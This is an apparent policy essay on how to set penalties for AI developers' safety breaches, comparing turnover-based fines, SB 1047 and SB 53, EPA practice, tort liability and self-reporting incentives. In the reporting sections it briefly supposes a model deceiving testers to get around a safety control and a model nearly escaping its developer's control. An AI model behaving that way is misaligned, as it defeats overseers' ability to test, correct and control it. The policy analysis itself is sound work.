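Turnover is a poor measure of what a company can afford or how dangerous it is. A retailer and a software company may have equal sales and very different profits. Germany's data protection authorities published a fining model in 2019, and a German court criticised it the next year for relying so heavily on worldwide turnover, according to Orrick's *EDPB Releases New Guidelines on the Calculation of Administrative Fines* (2022). The EDPB's method partly answers this criticism by putting seriousness first,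 but for any company with turnover above €500 million, the seriousness rating sets a percentage of the maximum fine, which is itself a percentage of turnover.

### Sales affected and years of infringement

European competition officials use turnover only as a limit and start from the sales that the infringement touched. The European Commission's *Fines for breaking EU Competition Law*, a factsheet from 2011, sets out the 2006 method:

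basic fine = (rate × affected annual sales × years), plus 15–25% of one year's affected sales in cartel cases

The rate can reach 30% and is usually 15–20% for cartels. Officials then adjust the sum for the company's conduct, and the fine can't exceed 10% of its total turnover.

This method replaced a lump sum that varied with the gravity of the infringement and grew by 10% for each year it lasted. The Commission came to think the lump sum left fines too low for large companies in long cartels, while Crowell & Moring's *European Commission Revises Guidelines for Setting Fines in Antitrust Cases* reports complaints that it discriminated against small companies.

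Affected sales are a sensible base for a cartel fine because the damage is an overcharge on those sales. The factsheet cites an OECD sample in which the median cartel raised prices by 15–20%. A cartel that lasts twice as long takes roughly twice as much from its customers.

An AI safety breach is different. Suppose the model without its safeguard earned $6 billion a year and officials chose a rate of 15%. The fine for a one-month breach would be $6 billion × 15% ÷ 12 = $75 million, well short of the $240 million. If the developer used the model only inside the company, it would have no sales and so face no fine, though an unguarded internal model can be dangerous too.

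The extra charge for cartels exists because a fine that grows with time is too weak to deter short infringements. The Commission calls it an "entry fee", meant to stop companies from even trying a cartel. A regulator that fined AI companies by duration would need a similar charge. At 15%, it would be $900 million in this example, twelve times the rest of the fine.

### SB 1047 and the cost of training

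California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, which the governor vetoed, would have based developers' penalties on the cost of training the model instead of the company's finances. A developer could have owed up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used for training for a first violation, and up to 30% for any later one. In its final form, the bill allowed this penalty only for violations that caused harm or posed an imminent risk to public safety. Auditors and companies that rent out computing power would have faced fixed maximum penalties starting at $50,000.

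The hypothetical developer spent $1 billion on computing to train its model, so the maximum fine is $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for a later one. At a one-in-four chance of detection, the expected fine is $25 million for a first violation and $75 million for a later one. The developer gains $60 million from the breach, so only the maximum fine for a later violation makes it unprofitable on average.

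An earlier version used the full cost of developing the model, excluding labour. The June 2024 text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) replaced this with the cost of computing, priced at the average market rate for cloud services at the time of training. This was probably an improvement. Accountants can argue for years over which costs belong to which model, but the amount of computing is a single quantity, which developers already had to know because it determined whether the bill covered them. Using market prices also prevents a laboratory from getting a smaller fine because its parent company supplies computing at a discount.

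Training cost also captures something that turnover misses. This table takes one model, with $1 billion of computing behind it, and changes only the owner:

| Basis | Independent developer, $20 billion turnover | Same developer in a group with $400 billion turnover | Laboratory with no revenue yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act maximum, counting the group | $600 million | $12 billion | €15 million, the fixed sum |
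| SB 1047 maximum, first violation | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| Competition formula, one month at 15% | $75 million | $75 million | $0 |

If the danger comes from the model, training cost is the only one of the three measures that scales the fine appropriately. A model that took more computing to train is often more capable, and a more capable model can often do more damage.

However, the computing used to train a model is an imperfect measure of how dangerous it is. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, so a model that would have carried a maximum fine of $100 million one year might carry a maximum of $20 million a few years later and be just as dangerous. A company can also make a model stronger after its main training, or copy much of a rival's ability by training on its outputs, at a fraction of the original cost. Basing the fine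 on computing gives companies at least a slight incentive to use these methods.

The cost of training also does not depend on the breach. It is the same whether the company filed a report late or left out a safeguard, and whether the model has a hundred users or a hundred million. Choosing a fine below SB 1047's maximum would still have required a severity scale, which the bill lacked.

SB 53, the law that California passed instead, bases its fines on neither turnover nor training cost. According to a California Legislature analysis of the bill, the maximum was cut from $10 million to $1 million, and reporting requirements were made lighter for developers with less than $500 million in revenue. A company's size still determines whether it can owe a penalty, but it doesn't affect the maximum. That $1 million is 0.2% of turnover for the smallest company that can owe it and 0.005% for the hypothetical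 developer.

### How EPA decides that a company can't pay

None of these bases depends on whether the company can pay the fine. EPA treats the two financial factors in the toxic chemicals law, ability to pay and ability to stay in business, as one question.

EPA has to show that its proposed penalty is appropriate, and it begins with public information such as a listed company's annual report. According to EPA's summary of its policies, a company that says it can't pay then has to prove it. The agency asks for a written explanation, three to five years of tax returns and internal accounts, and, where relevant, loan applications and financing agreements.

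Officials enter the figures into a computer model, which for corporations and partnerships is ABEL. ABEL projects future cash flow from past performance and compares it with the penalty. Under EPA's 1986 guidance, officials also count what the company will have to spend to comply with the rule.

The model's result isn't decisive, because cash flow is only one measure of ability to pay. Officials also look at cash, other liquid assets and the company's ability to borrow or sell shares. EPA's *Guidance on Evaluating a Violator's Ability to Pay a Civil Penalty* (2015) supplements the older guidance. Lion Technology's *EPA Memo Shows How Regulators Evaluate Ability-to-Pay Claims*, a summary by a compliance-training firm, lists the ways of raising money that a business must rule out, such as selling assets and delaying investments or payouts to owners. EPA accepts the claim if paying would cause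 undue hardship and prevent the company from meeting its ordinary and necessary expenses.

EPA can then reduce the penalty, spread it over time or do both. The reduction can be very large. In a case against a violator named Birnbaum, the regional office wanted a bigger penalty based on the guidelines, but the Environmental Appeals Board (1994) upheld one of $1,700 because the financial evidence supported it. EPA can still insist on a penalty that bankrupts a company if the company has a long history of violations or the harm is widespread. A company that can't afford the fine must also still pay the full cost of complying, such as installing the missing ventilation or doing the missing test.

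European officials are much stricter. They ask for five years of accounts, plus projections for the current year and the next two. They apply a rule from the Commission's 2006 competition guidelines, quoted in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Westfalische Drahtindustrie GmbH and Others v European Commission* (2016), that a company gets no reduction merely for making a loss. It has to show that the fine would irretrievably jeopardise its viability and destroy the value of its assets. The EDPB says even bankruptcy may not be enough if another owner is likely to buy the business and keep it running. The courts reason that a discount for weak finances would give "an unjustified competitive advantage" to the companies least suited to the market.

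### Losing money with billions in the bank

These tests are hard to apply to AI companies. Several of the best-known developers have made heavy losses even as their revenue grew quickly, and have covered those losses with investors' money. Many are private, so officials can't start from a public annual report.

Suppose the hypothetical developer, with its turnover of $20 billion, has annual costs of $30 billion and has just raised $40 billion in cash. It loses $10 billion a year, so it would appear unable to pay anything under a model like ABEL, which is based on past cash flow. But it can pay a $240 million fine, which is 0.6% of its cash, or about nine days of its losses.

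The company could reasonably reply that it has already promised the money to chip makers and data-centre builders. That may be true, and the contracts would show it. But if $35 billion of the $40 billion were committed, the remaining $5 billion would still cover the fine twenty times over. Officials should be more careful when investors have pledged the money in stages or paid partly in computing credits, since the company can then have far less cash than the headline figure.

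Under EPA's practice, a business has to consider delaying investments, among other options, before it claims that it can't afford a penalty. An AI company could also argue that its next training run is an ordinary and necessary expense, because without it the company would soon have nothing to sell. But a developer that can spend billions on a new model next year can postpone a small part of that spending. Losses that a company chooses to take in order to grow don't show hardship in the way that a failing factory's losses do.

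So a company that loses money but has just raised billions shouldn't count as unable to pay. The hard cases are elsewhere.

A group can put its riskiest model in a subsidiary that has few assets. EU officials would presume that the parent controls a wholly owned subsidiary. SB 1047 was narrower. Under it, courts would have held affiliated companies jointly liable only if the companies had purposely and unreasonably structured themselves to limit liability, and if that structure would frustrate recovery. An attorney general would have had to prove motive, which is harder than proving ownership.

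A start-up with a billion dollars from investors but no product has almost no turnover. This puts it in the EDPB's lowest tier, where the starting amount for even the most serious breach is at most €80,000 after the reduction for low turnover. Officials can decline to apply the reduction, and in this case they clearly should. The ability-to-pay rule is meant for laboratories that have neither revenue nor capital.

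**Non-profits.** A non-profit can't raise money by selling shares, and donors may have restricted how it spends the money it has. In Europe, its legal form doesn't exempt it from turnover-based fines, because the competition-law definition covers any entity engaged in economic activity, however it is funded. A non-profit that controls a large AI business could therefore have the business's turnover counted with its own.

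**Publishers of open models.** Some organisations release a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, for anyone to download. They may earn nothing from the model, so a fine based on its sales or the gain from it would be very small. The publisher might be a university group with no money or an advertising company with hundreds of billions in turnover, but the downloaded copies are equally hard to recall in both cases.

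### When the hazard doesn't shrink with the company

A small chemical shop usually has a small stock of chemicals, so a reduced fine roughly matches the reduced danger. But a small AI laboratory can hold a model as dangerous as a large company's, and people disagree about whether it should still get a reduced fine.

The first argument for considering ability to pay is that a regulator can't collect money a company doesn't have. Suppose a laboratory gained $5 million from a breach that had a one-in-four chance of detection. Becker's rule sets the fine at $20 million, but the laboratory has only $2 million to spare. Demanding the full sum would close the laboratory, and the regulator might still recover only a fraction of the fine. The engineers who maintain the safeguards would lose their jobs, and a liquidator, whose duty is to the creditors, would sell the model to the highest bidder. If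 the model is dangerous, that could be worse than leaving it with a chastened owner. Fines that only the largest companies can survive would also drive out their smaller competitors.

A fine of $2 million costs the laboratory $500,000 on average, so the breach leaves it $4.5 million ahead. Shavell's point that people with few assets have too little to lose applies here, and a discount makes the problem worse. The discount also gives investors a reason to develop risky models through thinly funded companies, where the fines would be lower. The European courts' concern about competitive advantage is stronger in AI than in most industries, because a laboratory that skips precautions may develop models faster than one that pays for them.

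Paying in instalments narrows the gap. If the laboratory could spare $2 million every year, ten annual instalments would total the full $20 million, though their present value would be lower. Instalments don't narrow the gap for a company that expects to be gone in two years.

EPA's refusal to discount the cost of compliance is probably the better answer. A regulator could accept the $2 million and still require the laboratory to restore the safeguard before it runs the model again. A poor laboratory would then pay less than a rich one for the same past breach, but the smaller fine wouldn't let it keep running the model without the safeguard.

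## The case for penalising mainly after harm

The formulas described so far all penalise breaches that harmed nobody. Some AI developers and legal scholars would leave most such breaches unpunished and make companies pay heavily when their models cause harm. On this view, the hypothetical developer that ran a model for 30 days without a required safeguard should owe little or nothing, because nobody was harmed.

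In July 2024, while California was debating SB 1047, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, sent the state assembly a letter asking lawmakers to concentrate on "holding companies responsible for causing actual catastrophes" (Anthropic, 2024). The company wrote that private firms lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks. But it argued that while fines before harm might make sense in a mature industry, finding out which precautions worked in AI still took original research, and a state agency could easily require the wrong ones.

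Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, makes a similar point by contrasting AI with carbon dioxide. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), he notes that a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, so a government can tax it by the tonne. Two AI models of the same size can differ greatly in how dangerous they are, and he doesn't think anyone can measure that difference in advance. After an accident, a court can at least base its estimate on what happened. Juries already put figures on lost wages and on pain and suffering, which is harder to value.

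Fines for violating safety frameworks may also fall hardest on the companies with the most detailed written commitments. Anthropic's leaders spent months on the company's framework, but applying it to a first product launch still "uncovered many ambiguities". If each accidental violation can cost $1 million, lawyers will recommend a vaguer framework.

The argument about small developers is weaker, because SB 1047 applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, or more than $10 million to adapt from such a model, and SB 53 fines only companies with revenue above $500 million. Anthropic warned that a new regulator with wide powers might hurt start-ups. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024), in a more general attack on SB 1047, complained of "unnecessary and arbitrary obstacles". Compliance does take a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. A team that costs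 $5 million a year takes 1% of revenue at a company with $500 million in revenue, and 0.025% at one with $20 billion.

### How SB 1047 acquired a harm condition

As the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) stood in April, a court could fine a developer for any violation, and the Attorney General had to sue whenever there was reasonable cause to suspect one. By June the California Legislature had made suing optional, but the fine still didn't depend on harm. Injunctions, which are court orders to do something or stop doing it, did depend on harm. The text that the California Legislature passed in August had these conditions the other way round:

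| Sanction | April and June 2024 | As passed in August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine on a developer for breaking its safety duties | Any violation | Only a violation that causes death, injury, property damage or theft, or is an imminent threat to public safety |
| Injunction | Only in response to harm or an imminent threat | No harm condition in the bill |
| Fine on an auditor or a company that rents out computing power | No separate fine | No harm condition |

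In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Calvin explains the new limit on fines as a response to concerns about "premature enforcement". He was a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supported the bill. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, said he believed the amendments had met "the core concerns expressed by Anthropic and many others in the industry" (Zeff, 2024, *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*).

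The legislature limited fines before harm more than Anthropic had asked. The company proposed keeping enforcement before harm for failing to write, publish or follow a safety plan, for materially false statements about the plan, and for imminent catastrophic risks. The state could then still have acted against the hypothetical developer for ignoring its own framework. The final bill would have allowed a fine only if the state proved an imminent threat, so the parties would again have had to argue over how likely a disaster was.

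Anthropic got less than it wanted on injunctions. In a second letter that August, Anthropic (2024) called the Attorney General's power to seek injunctions before any harm "substantially narrower" than the earlier enforcement powers, but "still a vector for overreach". Calvin points out that Californian courts grant injunctions only against acts that threaten irreparable injury.

The legislature also adopted a version of Anthropic's plan for judging a company after a disaster. In deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could consider how good its framework was, how closely the developer had followed it, and how it compared with those of similar developers. A company that had documented a good framework could use it as evidence of care, but if the company had ignored the framework, the victim's lawyer could use it as evidence against the company.

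The harm condition had some odd results. The state could have fined an auditor for a knowing misrepresentation that hurt nobody, but it could not have fined a developer for never hiring an auditor unless harm followed. The bill's main target was disasters that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, yet a violation that caused even minor property damage would have exposed a developer to the full fine. California left the harm condition out of SB 53.

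### Shavell's four tests

Shavell's work on risky acts supports fining them before harm when injurers can't pay, but he also set out when it is better to wait until harm occurs. His *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983; published in a law journal in 1984) lists four factors: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for all the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run. The hypothetical developer discussed earlier has assets of $100 billion and a model that could contribute to a $1 trillion disaster, so its assets could cover at most a tenth of the harm.

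One argument for liability is that developers know their own models best. Weil doubts that Congress could learn enough to write rules that reliably make AI safe. But he admits that "even the leading labs don't really know how to build safe systems right now". Liability would give them a reason to find out, or to wait until somebody else does. It would have less effect on a developer whose leaders think the danger is imaginary. Anthropic saw it as an advantage that honest sceptics could ignore risks they didn't believe in, "at their own peril", but most of the harm would fall on other people.

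Ability to pay strongly favours regulation, because the developer can lose at most a tenth of what the disaster would cost. Insurance wouldn't close the gap. Weil understands that policies currently cover at most around $10 billion, which is enough for about 1,000 deaths at $10 million per life, roughly the value that American agencies use.

Whether anyone would sue depends on the accident. Weil thinks suing over harm from AI is easier than suing over climate change, because a specific system does the damage and the victim knows whose it is. That is true of a chatbot that gives a customer dangerous advice, but less so of a cyberattack by someone who used a model in secret, since the victims would have to discover which model it was and show that the missing safeguard mattered. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care that people could trace such harms back to their models.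 A large enough disaster might also leave no working court in which to sue.

Liability is usually cheaper to run than regulation, because courts act only after somebody is hurt, while a regulator has to monitor careful companies as well as careless ones. The saving is probably small here. Few companies train models on this scale, so monitoring them all would cost very little compared with a $1 trillion disaster. A single trial over a model's part in an attack could also take years of expert evidence.

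A tenfold shortfall in the developer's ability to pay matters more than a modest saving in running costs, so these results should not be given equal weight. Shavell concluded that liability should mainly control the typical accident, and that activities with significant hazards to health or the environment also need direct regulation. In a companion article, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), he found that neither method is always better and that using both generally works best. An AI developer seems to need both, because it can cause ordinary accidents as well as disasters that it could never pay for.

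### Weil's punitive damages

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes so large that compensation wouldn't be feasible. Ordinary liability fails in these cases because developers have limited assets. Weil would instead make developers pay for that risk in smaller cases that could easily have gone much worse, through punitive damages added to the victim's compensation.

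Suppose the hypothetical developer's month without a safeguard carried a 1-in-10,000 chance of the $1 trillion disaster. It also carried a one-in-five chance of a smaller accident, in which an amateur used the model to make a poison and did $20 million of harm. A simplified version of the calculation, which assumes that the victims sue and win, has four steps:

1. The expected cost of the disaster is $1 trillion ÷ 10,000 = $100 million.
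2. Ordinary damages for the poisoning are $20 million, which is $4 million on average. The developer gains $60 million from the lapse, so it goes ahead.
3. To make the developer bear the $100 million as well, the court divides it by the chance of the poisoning: $100 million ÷ 0.2 = $500 million in punitive damages.
4. If the poisoning happens, the developer pays $520 million. That is $104 million on average, so the lapse no longer pays.

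The developer would also lose $10 million on average in the disaster itself, which doesn't change either result. Step 3 follows Becker's rule, but divides by the chance of a suitable accident instead of the chance of detection.

Weil would impose most of the punitive damages for accidents whose prevention would also have made the disaster less likely, so the developer wouldn't owe $500 million in every lawsuit. The poisoning qualifies if the same safeguard protects against both the poisoning and the disaster. Someone the model had libelled would probably get only ordinary damages.

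The economist Robin Hanson had earlier proposed something closer to a penalty schedule. Under his fixed formula, punitive damages would rise with the number of items an accident matched on a checklist of ways that AI could kill everyone. Weil finds the checklist arbitrary, partly because many of its items aren't yes-or-no questions. He would welcome a statute that made juries follow a formula if they could easily estimate its inputs, but he doesn't think they can yet.

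This approach still depends on an estimate of risk, because Step 1 uses the chance of a disaster. That is a problem for anyone who prefers it on the grounds that harm is observable and risk is guesswork. If an expert persuaded the jury that the chance was 1 in 100,000, the punitive damages would fall to $50 million and the lapse would be profitable again. Weil replies that juries needn't get each case right as long as they don't consistently lean in one direction. He adds that a regulator needs to know even more, because it must know what to do about the risk as well as how large it is. That is a good argument against a regulator that designs the safeguards itself, but it doesn't work against one that fines a company for dropping a safeguard from the company's own framework and bases the fine on what the company gained.

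American law would also have to change. Weil explains that punitive damages currently require malice or recklessness, and that the Constitution limits the ratio of punitive to ordinary damages. In this example, that ratio is 25 to 1. He also wants strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Weil notes in *Your AI Breaks It?* that the law already applies this rule to people who blast with dynamite or keep a pet tiger.

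### Breaches with no victim

When the interviewer asked about lawsuits under this scheme, Weil said the person suing would be "whoever is harmed". So in the example, four out of five lapses cause no poisoning and lead to no lawsuit, and the developer keeps its $60 million. Weil could fairly answer that the developer has to decide before it knows whether a lapse will cause a poisoning, and that the $500 million already makes up for the lapses nobody sues over.

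This works only if small accidents are fairly common. If the chance of the poisoning were 1 in 1,000, the punitive damages would have to be $100 billion, which is everything the developer owns. A danger that caused no small accidents before the disaster would never produce a case. A missing document or a false statement to an auditor usually wouldn't either, because no one suffers an injury that they could take to court.

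Companies might also prevent the accidents without preventing the disaster. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil concedes that liability could give them strong incentives to "eliminate warning shots" while doing little about the catastrophic risk. A cheap filter that stopped amateurs but not skilled users might cut the chance of the poisoning from 1 in 5 to 1 in 100. If the punitive damages stayed at $500 million, the developer's average cost would fall from $104 million to $5.2 million, but the disaster would be as likely as before. Weil proposes giving heavy weight to how far preventing the smaller harm would also prevent the larger one, but the experts would have to estimate that too.

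Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung would give lawsuits a smaller role, mostly as a "gap-filler" until governments regulate AI properly. Weil (2024) disagrees in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, arguing that liability deals directly with the core problem. The two positions are fairly close in practice, because Weil accepts that some safety rules would help, provided that they don't displace lawsuits. A breach of those rules could also help a victim's case, since courts can treat it as negligence in itself.

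For developers that can't pay, or don't believe in the danger, Weil's main answer is compulsory insurance. A regulator would estimate the worst harm a model could do, and the developer could release the model only if it found an insurer willing to cover that much. Insurers lose money when they underestimate a risk, so they would probably be more cautious than the developer, and they would decide whether to cover the model before anyone got hurt. Weil was still developing the idea in 2026. Harvard College (2026) advertised a talk that February in which he would propose insurance requirements that rise with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities.

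The $10 billion ceiling is a difficulty because it is 1% of the cost of the disaster in the example. Weil would push insurers to find out how much more they can cover, and leave the rest to punitive damages. The insurance rule would also need its own sanction. A developer that released a model without cover would have hurt nobody, but the state couldn't sensibly wait for a disaster before enforcing the rule, so it would have to fine the company or stop the release.

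## The case for discretion, reporting incentives and stop orders over fixed fines

Some critics of penalty schedules agree that the state should act before anyone is hurt, but don't want it to rely mainly on fixed fines. AI safety rules are new, and nobody can yet say with much confidence which breaches are dangerous and which trivial. Officials also get most of what they know about a model from the company that built it. These critics therefore want officials to be free to forgive a company that reports its own problem and to shut down a model whose owner won't fix one, which a table of fines does not provide for.

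### From a quiet word to the loss of a licence

The best-known version of this view is responsive regulation. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, arrange an agency's sanctions in a pyramid. Their example, which might suit workplace safety or nursing homes, has six levels:

1. Persuasion
2. A warning letter
3. A civil fine
4. Criminal prosecution
5. A shutdown or a suspended licence
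6. Permanent loss of the licence

Officials start with the mildest enforcement measure, move to harsher ones only when a company refuses to cooperate, and forgive it when it starts complying. Most cases should end at the first step.

One reason to start gently is that people inside a company often disagree. Braithwaite watched inspections of coal mines and nursing homes, and saw managers take the inspector aside to say that head office had refused to pay for a safety improvement, then point out the problem and the files that documented it. Managers said such things to inspectors who arrived as friendly persuaders but told tough enforcers little. The agency also had to punish companies sometimes, or informants had less to gain by talking. At an AI developer, an official could learn more from an engineer who knows that a filter is off than from any published framework.

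The other reason is that an agency needs sanctions of several sizes. If its only power is to take a television station off the air, it will hardly ever use it, and the stations know that. The heaviest sanction can also be too small to outweigh what a company gains from a breach. California's SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million, even for a lapse worth $60 million to the company.

Ayres and Braithwaite think that a heavier maximum sanction lets officials settle more cases by persuasion. A study of 96 Australian agencies found a group that almost never used its enormous powers, such as taking over banks or stopping production on oil rigs. This fits the theory, but it would also fit agencies that had grown too close to their industries. The study couldn't measure whether the agencies achieved their goals.

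### What a formula does to the ladder

A formula makes the third level more believable. A company that ignores a warning letter can look up what it will owe, and so can the official it might otherwise persuade to accept less. This matters because companies have good reason to stall. Ayres and Braithwaite discuss economic modelling by Langbein and Kerwin, in which a company may hold out even when compliance would be cheap, because delay postpones the cost and may win concessions. Stalling becomes unprofitable if the penalty grows quickly enough. Even the FRONTIER bill's penalty of $1 million a day would be too small for the hypothetical developer, which gained $2 million a day.

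If a formula makes a fine automatic for every breach, an official can't waive the fine in return for full disclosure and a quick repair.

Ayres and Braithwaite describe a second pyramid, for whole industries. It begins with self-regulation. The next level is "enforced self-regulation", in which companies write their own rules and the state approves and enforces them. Above that is ordinary regulation with discretionary punishment, and at the top is automatic punishment. They compare automatic punishment to an army burning the bridges behind it, which proves that the army won't retreat but also makes retreat impossible. SB 53 is close to enforced self-regulation, except that no official approves a developer's framework before it becomes binding. By this reasoning, automatic fines for AI developers should come only after looser methods have failed.

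Existing penalty schedules allow some flexibility. The EPA can respond to a technical violation with a notice that carries no fine, and the NRC normally imposes no fine if a company finds and fixes its own problem. Both agencies have built these milder responses into their penalty formulas.

### When silence is cheaper than a report

Suppose a developer discovers that its model has been deceiving testers to get around a safety control. California requires the developer to report this even if nobody was hurt. An honest report would also reveal that the developer had skipped a check required by its own framework.

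In this example, a court would fine the company the full $1 million for the skipped check and another $1 million for failing to report. If the company stays silent, the state has a one-in-four chance of discovering both violations.

- **Report:** the company pays $1 million for the skipped check.
- **Stay silent:** it pays $2 million one time in four, or $500,000 on average.

A company saves half a million dollars by not reporting the incident. Reporting would be cheaper only if the state had a better than even chance of discovering the incident itself, fined companies more than $3 million for not reporting, or fined those that came forward less than $500,000.

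SB 53 bars developers from adopting rules that stop certain employees from reporting dangers or violations, according to ZwillGen's *Artificial Intelligence*, a law firm's summary. This should raise the chance that violations are discovered. The law also exempts incident reports from public records requests, according to the California Legislature's digest of the bill, so a report does less damage to a company's reputation. A court might be lenient with a developer that reported its own violation, but the penalty clause doesn't guarantee this, and a cautious lawyer would probably assume no leniency.

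### EPA's discount for confession

EPA's *Incentives for Self-Policing* (2000), usually called the audit policy, makes that promise in writing. A company that meets nine conditions pays none of the gravity-based penalty from the matrix:

1. It found the violation through an audit or a compliance system.
2. No law, permit or order required the test that found it.
3. It told EPA within 21 days, or sooner if the law says so.
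4. It came forward before the government or anyone else was likely to expose the violation.
5. It fixed the problem and any harm, usually within 60 days.
6. It agreed to prevent a recurrence.
7. It had no similar violation at the same site in the past three years, and no pattern of them across its sites in the past five.
8. The violation caused no serious harm, posed no imminent and substantial danger, and didn't breach an order or settlement.
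9. It cooperated with EPA.

A company that meets every condition except the first gets 75% off. In the AI example, the credit would work like this:

| Credit for reporting | Cost of reporting | Average cost of silence | Reporting is cheaper if the chance of discovery is |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,000,000 | $500,000 | Above 50% |
| 75% | $250,000 | $500,000 | Above 12.5% |
| 100% | $0 | $500,000 | Anything above zero |

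Even when a company gets full credit, EPA can take back the money the company gained from the violation. This is meant to stop companies from profiting first and confessing later, but it makes confessing less attractive. The hypothetical developer faces a fine of $240 million for its month without a safeguard. If it confessed and returned only its gain, it would pay $60 million. If it stayed silent, it would have a one-in-four chance of paying $240 million, which also averages $60 million. The two amounts are always equal when the fine is the gain divided by the chance of detection. So the regulator needs a separate penalty for not reporting, and in this simple case even a modest one would make confessing cheaper.

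By October 1999, about 670 organisations had used the policy to disclose actual or possible violations at more than 2,700 facilities. In a survey of users, 88% said they would use it again, but we can't infer much from that about companies that did not disclose violations.

The 15-day and 72-hour deadlines do not by themselves prevent regulators from copying the policy for AI. EPA requires the discovery to be voluntary, but the report can be legally required. If the law sets a deadline shorter than EPA's 21 days, the shorter one applies. To get the credit, a developer in California would have to report within 15 days, and one in New York within 72 hours.

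Deciding when the reporting period should start is harder. EPA starts it when any employee has a reasonable basis for believing that a violation may have occurred. New York's 72 hours run from the company's "determination", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), and a company can delay that determination. EPA's test would prevent this delay, but combined with a 72-hour limit it would produce many reports from people who didn't yet understand what had happened.

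Two of EPA's conditions, voluntary discovery and the absence of imminent danger, would fit AI badly. SB 53 requires developers to follow their own frameworks, so a problem found by a test the framework promises is arguably not a voluntary discovery. A developer that promised many tests would then get less credit than one that promised few. The exclusion for imminent danger would deny credit for the reports a state most needs, including those California requires within 24 hours, although EPA said in 2000 that it had never refused credit on that ground. An AI regulator could perhaps keep part of the discount for dangerous incidents and exclude only those that caused serious harm.

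### Reports that the enforcer never sees

American aviation separates the people who receive safety reports from the people who punish violations. Since 1975, pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others have been able to report safety problems to NASA, which removes the names and passes on the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can fine a pilot or suspend a licence, promises not to ask for these reports or use them in enforcement, except in cases of crimes and accidents.

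If the FAA learns of the violation some other way, the report still helps. Under FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), officials may record a violation but won't impose a fine or suspension if four conditions are met:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime, accident or lack of competence.
- The FAA hasn't found the person in violation in the past five years.
- The person reported to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of when they should have known about it.

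NASA returns the strip of the form that identifies the sender, who can use it as proof of filing. According to *CALLBACK*, the reporting system's newsletter, the system receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in total.

A copy of this system wouldn't replace the reports that AI developers must already file. The FAA still requires every report due under its other rules, and a state would presumably do the same. Reports would also be hard to keep anonymous. There are only a handful of frontier developers, far fewer than there are pilots, so a description of how a model misbehaved might be enough to identify its developer.

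A protected reporting channel would be more useful for near misses that companies don't have to report. During SB 53's passage, lawmakers limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Engineers could use the channel to describe a model that almost escaped its developer's control, and the state would lose little by promising not to punish anyone over what they report.

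The programme mostly protects individuals, but AI fines fall on companies. The FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2016) is a closer model in that respect, because it lets companies approved to design or build aircraft disclose their own apparent violations.

### Orders to stop, restrict or repair

Regulators impose a fine after the breach, when the danger has passed. An order on day 10 to restore the safeguard would have prevented 20 days of exposure and $40 million of the hypothetical developer's gain. To issue it, the regulator would only have needed to know which safeguard was missing, without putting a price on the risk.

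An official can order a repair, limit a model to certain users or functions, install an outside monitor at the company's expense, or suspend the model altogether. Suspension can cost far more than most fines. If a model earns $6 billion a year, or about $16.4 million a day, a 15-day suspension would cost the company about $247 million in sales, slightly more than the $240 million fine. It would also hurt customers who had built their businesses on the model, which makes a long suspension as hard to carry out as taking a television station off the air, and narrower orders easier to use.

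If the only penalty is an order to comply, a company keeps everything it earned before the order came, so it gives up nothing by breaking the rule until somebody notices. Disobeying the order must also carry a fine. A fixed daily sum works well here because the regulator is already watching, so the fine doesn't have to make up for a low chance of detection. The FRONTIER bill's fine of $10 million a day for disobeying an emergency order is five times what the developer gained each day.

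A stop order can't recall a model once the public has downloaded its weights. Officials also can't stop what they don't know about, as the NRC found at Davis-Besse, so the incentive to report is very important here.

The European Commission has much stronger powers than an American attorney general. Article 93 of the AI Act lets it ask a provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These are formally requests, but the Commission can fine a provider that ignores one. New York's attorney general can sue for a civil penalty, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, and the penalty clause in SB 53 is similar.

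| What the enforcer wants | European Commission | Attorney general in California or New York |
|---|---|---|
| A missing safeguard restored | Can request it and fine a refusal | Must persuade the company, or ask a court under some other law |
| A model restricted or withdrawn | Can request it and fine a refusal | The same |
| An outside monitor | Can make a provider's offered commitments binding | Most likely through a settlement |

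Both states have general laws that let the attorney general ask a court to stop illegal business practices, and these might cover a developer's breach of its framework. That would be a new use of these laws, and the developer would certainly contest it. A settlement can include almost any terms the company will accept, but a company that risks only $1 million has little reason to accept much.

### Private oversight in exchange for protection

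Another alternative to fixed fines is to reward companies for taking care. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that the government license several private bodies to oversee AI developers, who could choose whether to join one. If a body certified that a developer met a heightened standard of care, victims could no longer sue the developer under tort law for harm that users caused with its models.

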